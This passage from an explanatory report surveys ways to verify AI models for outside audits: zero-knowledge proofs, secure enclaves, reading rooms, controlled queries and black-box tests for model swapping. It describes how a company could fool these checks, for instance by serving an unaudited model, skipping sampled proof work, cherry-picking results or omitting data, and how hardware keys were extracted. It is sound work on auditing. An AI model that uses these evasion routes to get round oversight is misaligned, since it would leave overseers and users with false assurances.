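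To show how a model behaves, which a hash can't do, the company can publish a zero-knowledge proof that it ran a stated computation correctly on the committed file. The proof reveals only the result. Like Freivalds' check for matrix multiplication, it relies on random tests. The company writes each step of the computation as equations, then has to satisfy random combinations of those equations. If any step were wrong, the test would almost certainly fail. Other random numbers hide the secret values.

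Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed a complete audit of this kind:

1. The company commits to each item of training data and uses a public source of random numbers to fix the order in which the model will see them.
2. It trains the model and proves, batch by batch, that the weights changed as the training method requires. It then commits to the final weights.
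3. An outsider sends a question in the form of a program, such as one that compares every training image with a photographer's work.
4. The company runs the program on the committed data and weights, and publishes the answer with another proof.

A copyright audit of 1,020 flower photographs cost $108, or about ten cents per image. Checking whether a film recommender was suppressing an item cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. Proving the training cost more, but as little as $282 for an image classifier if the company accepted a loss of up to 1% in accuracy. Anyone can check one of the proofs in about ten milliseconds. They have to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, but not the company, an auditor or a chip maker. The method reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect whether somebody tampered with the data before the company committed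 to it.

### Proofs for larger models

Those image classifiers and recommenders were tiny compared with a chatbot. It is now possible to prove that a language model produced a given answer, though this still takes a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system for models with about 32 billion weights, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 401 billion. That model uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, or word fragment.

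| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. Pogorelec (2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A company could afford this for an audit or a sample of replies, but hardly for every conversation.

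The two new systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, but each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but by default each proof confirms only one token, and it can't show that the company cut a reply short. Solberg adds that Anthropic's team proved the protocol sound in Lean but only tested the programs that implement it.

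Both systems replace the model's normal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary chips can round the same calculation differently between runs. This changes the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and scored 81.8% on MMLU compared with the original's 83.2%. A proof about the whole-number version applies to users' answers only if the company serves them that version.

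*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes committing to the model as it runs and proving only a random sample of its calculations, with some tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, a company could skip almost half the work on every reply and still pass. Reducing that to a tenth of the work takes about 6.6 times as many samples. The main test used a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and a proof took 450 seconds.

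### Testing inside a sealed processor

Auditing with secure hardware takes far less computation. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where the processor encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The processor can also sign a hash of the software it has loaded, using a key that depends on secrets built in at the factory. Outsiders can then check the signature to confirm which software is running, a process called attestation.

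Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to bring together a company's secret model and an evaluator's secret questions:

1. One side rents the enclave, and both ask it for a signed hash of its software.
2. Each side compares the hash with the software they agreed on. They can rebuild most of that software from public source code to confirm what the hash stands for.
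3. The company sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions.
4. Each side approves the other's code. Any hidden parts may use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down.

They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions from MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, and separately on questions from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in a local context. They believe this was the first time the technology had protected both one organisation's commercial model and another's private test at once. A 2024 pilot with the UK's institute and Anthropic had used GPT-2, a small public model, with five rows of data.

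The enclave added less than 5% to the computation. On newer Nvidia chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1–3% for running well-configured language models and 10–13% for training. Poor configuration raised the slowdown for running models to 30–40%. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still described a substantial gap between demonstrations of this technology and production systems.

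Users of an enclave have to trust the hardware makers, usually Intel or AMD for the main processor and Nvidia for the AI chip. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would need a manufacturer's help to break the protection. In their pilot, though, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators' questions were safe from Google only if the chips were secure. In 2025, researchers without a manufacturer's help used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines. The attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud company has.

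### Reading rooms and controlled queries

A reading room lets people inspect confidential data but limits what they can take away. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI over copyright, including Sarah Silverman, agreed with the company on rules for inspecting its training data. Their representatives could use a computer without an internet connection at OpenAI's San Francisco office, after signing a confidentiality agreement and leaving their phones and cameras outside. They could take notes, with restrictions. Searching the data for a book shows whether it is included much more directly than membership inference does.

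The method needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of expert time, and the company still controls the inspection environment. In a separate lawsuit, lawyers for *The New York Times* said they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data when OpenAI's engineers erased search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original file names and folders, so it couldn't reliably show where the newspaper's articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI disputed their account of the cause.

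Inspectors also need to know that the company has shown them the real files. If the company published a hash of the files when it trained the model, inspectors can hash the files on the computer and check that the two match. Otherwise, they have to rely on the company's records and on the penalties for misleading a court.

In a controlled query, the auditor submits a program, the company runs it on the data, and the auditor sees only an approved result, not the data itself. To check for contamination, for instance, an auditor could ask how many of 1,000 test questions appear in the training data. If the answer were 300, the auditor could start correcting the test score, as in the earlier example.

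Even totals can reveal private information about individuals. Suppose an auditor asks how many patients in a dataset have a certain disease, then asks again excluding one named person. If the total falls by one, that person has the disease. The company can limit the questions or add small random errors to the answers, which makes the audit somewhat less accurate. The auditor must also trust the company to run the program honestly on the right data, unless the program runs in an enclave or comes with a proof.

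### Proofs about training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince someone else which data produced a set of weights. In one approach, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. A verifier can then pick some stretches of training, repeat them with the recorded data, and see whether each one leads to the next checkpoint (*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, 2023).

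Repeating a random sample of the training takes less computation than repeating all of it, but can easily miss a small deception. Suppose the training has 1,000 stretches and the developer has faked the records for ten. Repeating 50 at random takes about 5% of the computation used in the original training, and misses all ten about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, an auditor would have to repeat about 260 stretches, or roughly a quarter of the training. Choi and colleagues add a check based on how models tend to do temporarily better on data they have just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data listed for that point, the record may be false.

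It is harder to show that the developer used no other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a company could train on a private collection first and present the result as its starting point, and every later stage of training would still pass verification. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence that the first checkpoint was random or came from a known public model. Choi and colleagues describe how the developer can commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

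Repeating a stretch of training requires the data and weights, so it has to happen somewhere the company considers safe. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a model's answers, because it runs for a long time and each step depends on the last. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reports that some existing cryptographic methods are restricted to tiny architectures.

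One of the newer systems, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), took 130.6 seconds to prove the calculations it covers for one 512-token sample on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, covering a trillion tokens of training text one sample at a time would take about 8,000 years. A developer could use many machines or prove only a random selection of samples, but such a selection can miss a small amount of undisclosed data.

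### Is the public using the model that was audited?

Suppose auditors approve a medical chatbot in March, and a patient uses it in June. Song lists several ways the company could have saved money in between, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, changing the hidden instructions, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. The patient would see only the reply, which might look normal.

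Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, connect the audit to the patient's reply with enclaves:

1. **In March,** an enclave runs the auditors' test on the model. It publishes a signed record in a public log, linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score.
2. **When the service starts,** another enclave fetches that record and hashes the weights the company loads. If the hashes don't match, it stops.
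3. **In June,** the enclave returns the patient's reply with a signature linking the question, the reply, the model and the audit score. The patient's software checks the signature against the log.

The patient could later show the signed reply to a regulator. The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. Enclaves on newer AI chips should remove most of that extra cost. The prototype required everyone to trust Amazon, which made the secure hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware so that people can choose which result to believe, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model.

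To fit the model into the enclave, the researchers stored its weights less precisely. Their system can certify that a compressed model came from the original, which would let a company have the compressed model audited and serve the original, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the MMLU benchmark and the fuller version 58.9%, though other differences in the set-up contributed to the gap. Auditors should therefore test the exact version the public will use, including its hidden instructions.

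At least one company, Tinfoil, already sells a service with part of this protection. It says it can guarantee cryptographically which published weights it is serving (Tinfoil, 2026).

Where a company offers no such guarantee, outsiders can examine only the outputs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the public service with an authentic copy of the model. For each prompt, the tester collects one reply from the service and many from the copy, then ranks them by how typical they are of the authentic model. If the two models are the same, the service's reply is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, about ten of the service's replies should fall in the least typical tenth. If 25 do, the tester has good reason to suspect that the service is running a different model, since this would happen by chance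 less than once in 10,000 tests. The prompts look like ordinary questions, so the company can't easily detect the test and send those requests to the authentic model.

Outsiders rarely have an authentic copy of a commercial model. Auditors could instead save a large set of replies in March and compare them with new ones in June, but an honest company may have changed its hidden instructions or the randomness of its replies by then. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish these changes from swapping models on some requests. Such changes tend to shift all the replies together, whereas swapping leaves a few replies that are unusual for the claimed model.

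Occasional swaps are still easy to miss. If the company swaps the model on 5% of requests, a 60-prompt test will contain no swapped replies about 5% of the time. Otherwise it will usually contain about three, which the tester still has to recognise. Even if the tester finds no swaps, the patient can't know from the test which model wrote their own reply.

### Choosing the test and the data

A valid signature or proof shows only that a particular test ran on a particular model. If all the questions were about adults, a proven score of 90% is little help to the parent of a sick child. Companies can also choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite research by Singh and others (2025), who found that one leading company had tried 27 private versions of its model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and then published the best. All 27 scores could have had valid signatures. Evaluators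 can prevent this by keeping their questions secret and recording every attempt in a public log, so that the company can't practise privately or hide its failures.

Commitments to training data have a similar weakness, because a hash covers only the files the company chose to include. A company that left out a folder of pirated books could truthfully prove that the committed files contain none of them. A proof of the whole training process from a random start would show that the folder wasn't used directly, but such proofs exist only for small models. Even with such a proof, the company could have had another model summarise the books and committed to the summaries. To detect this, an investigator would have to trace where the files came from by asking for download records and talking to the people who collected them.
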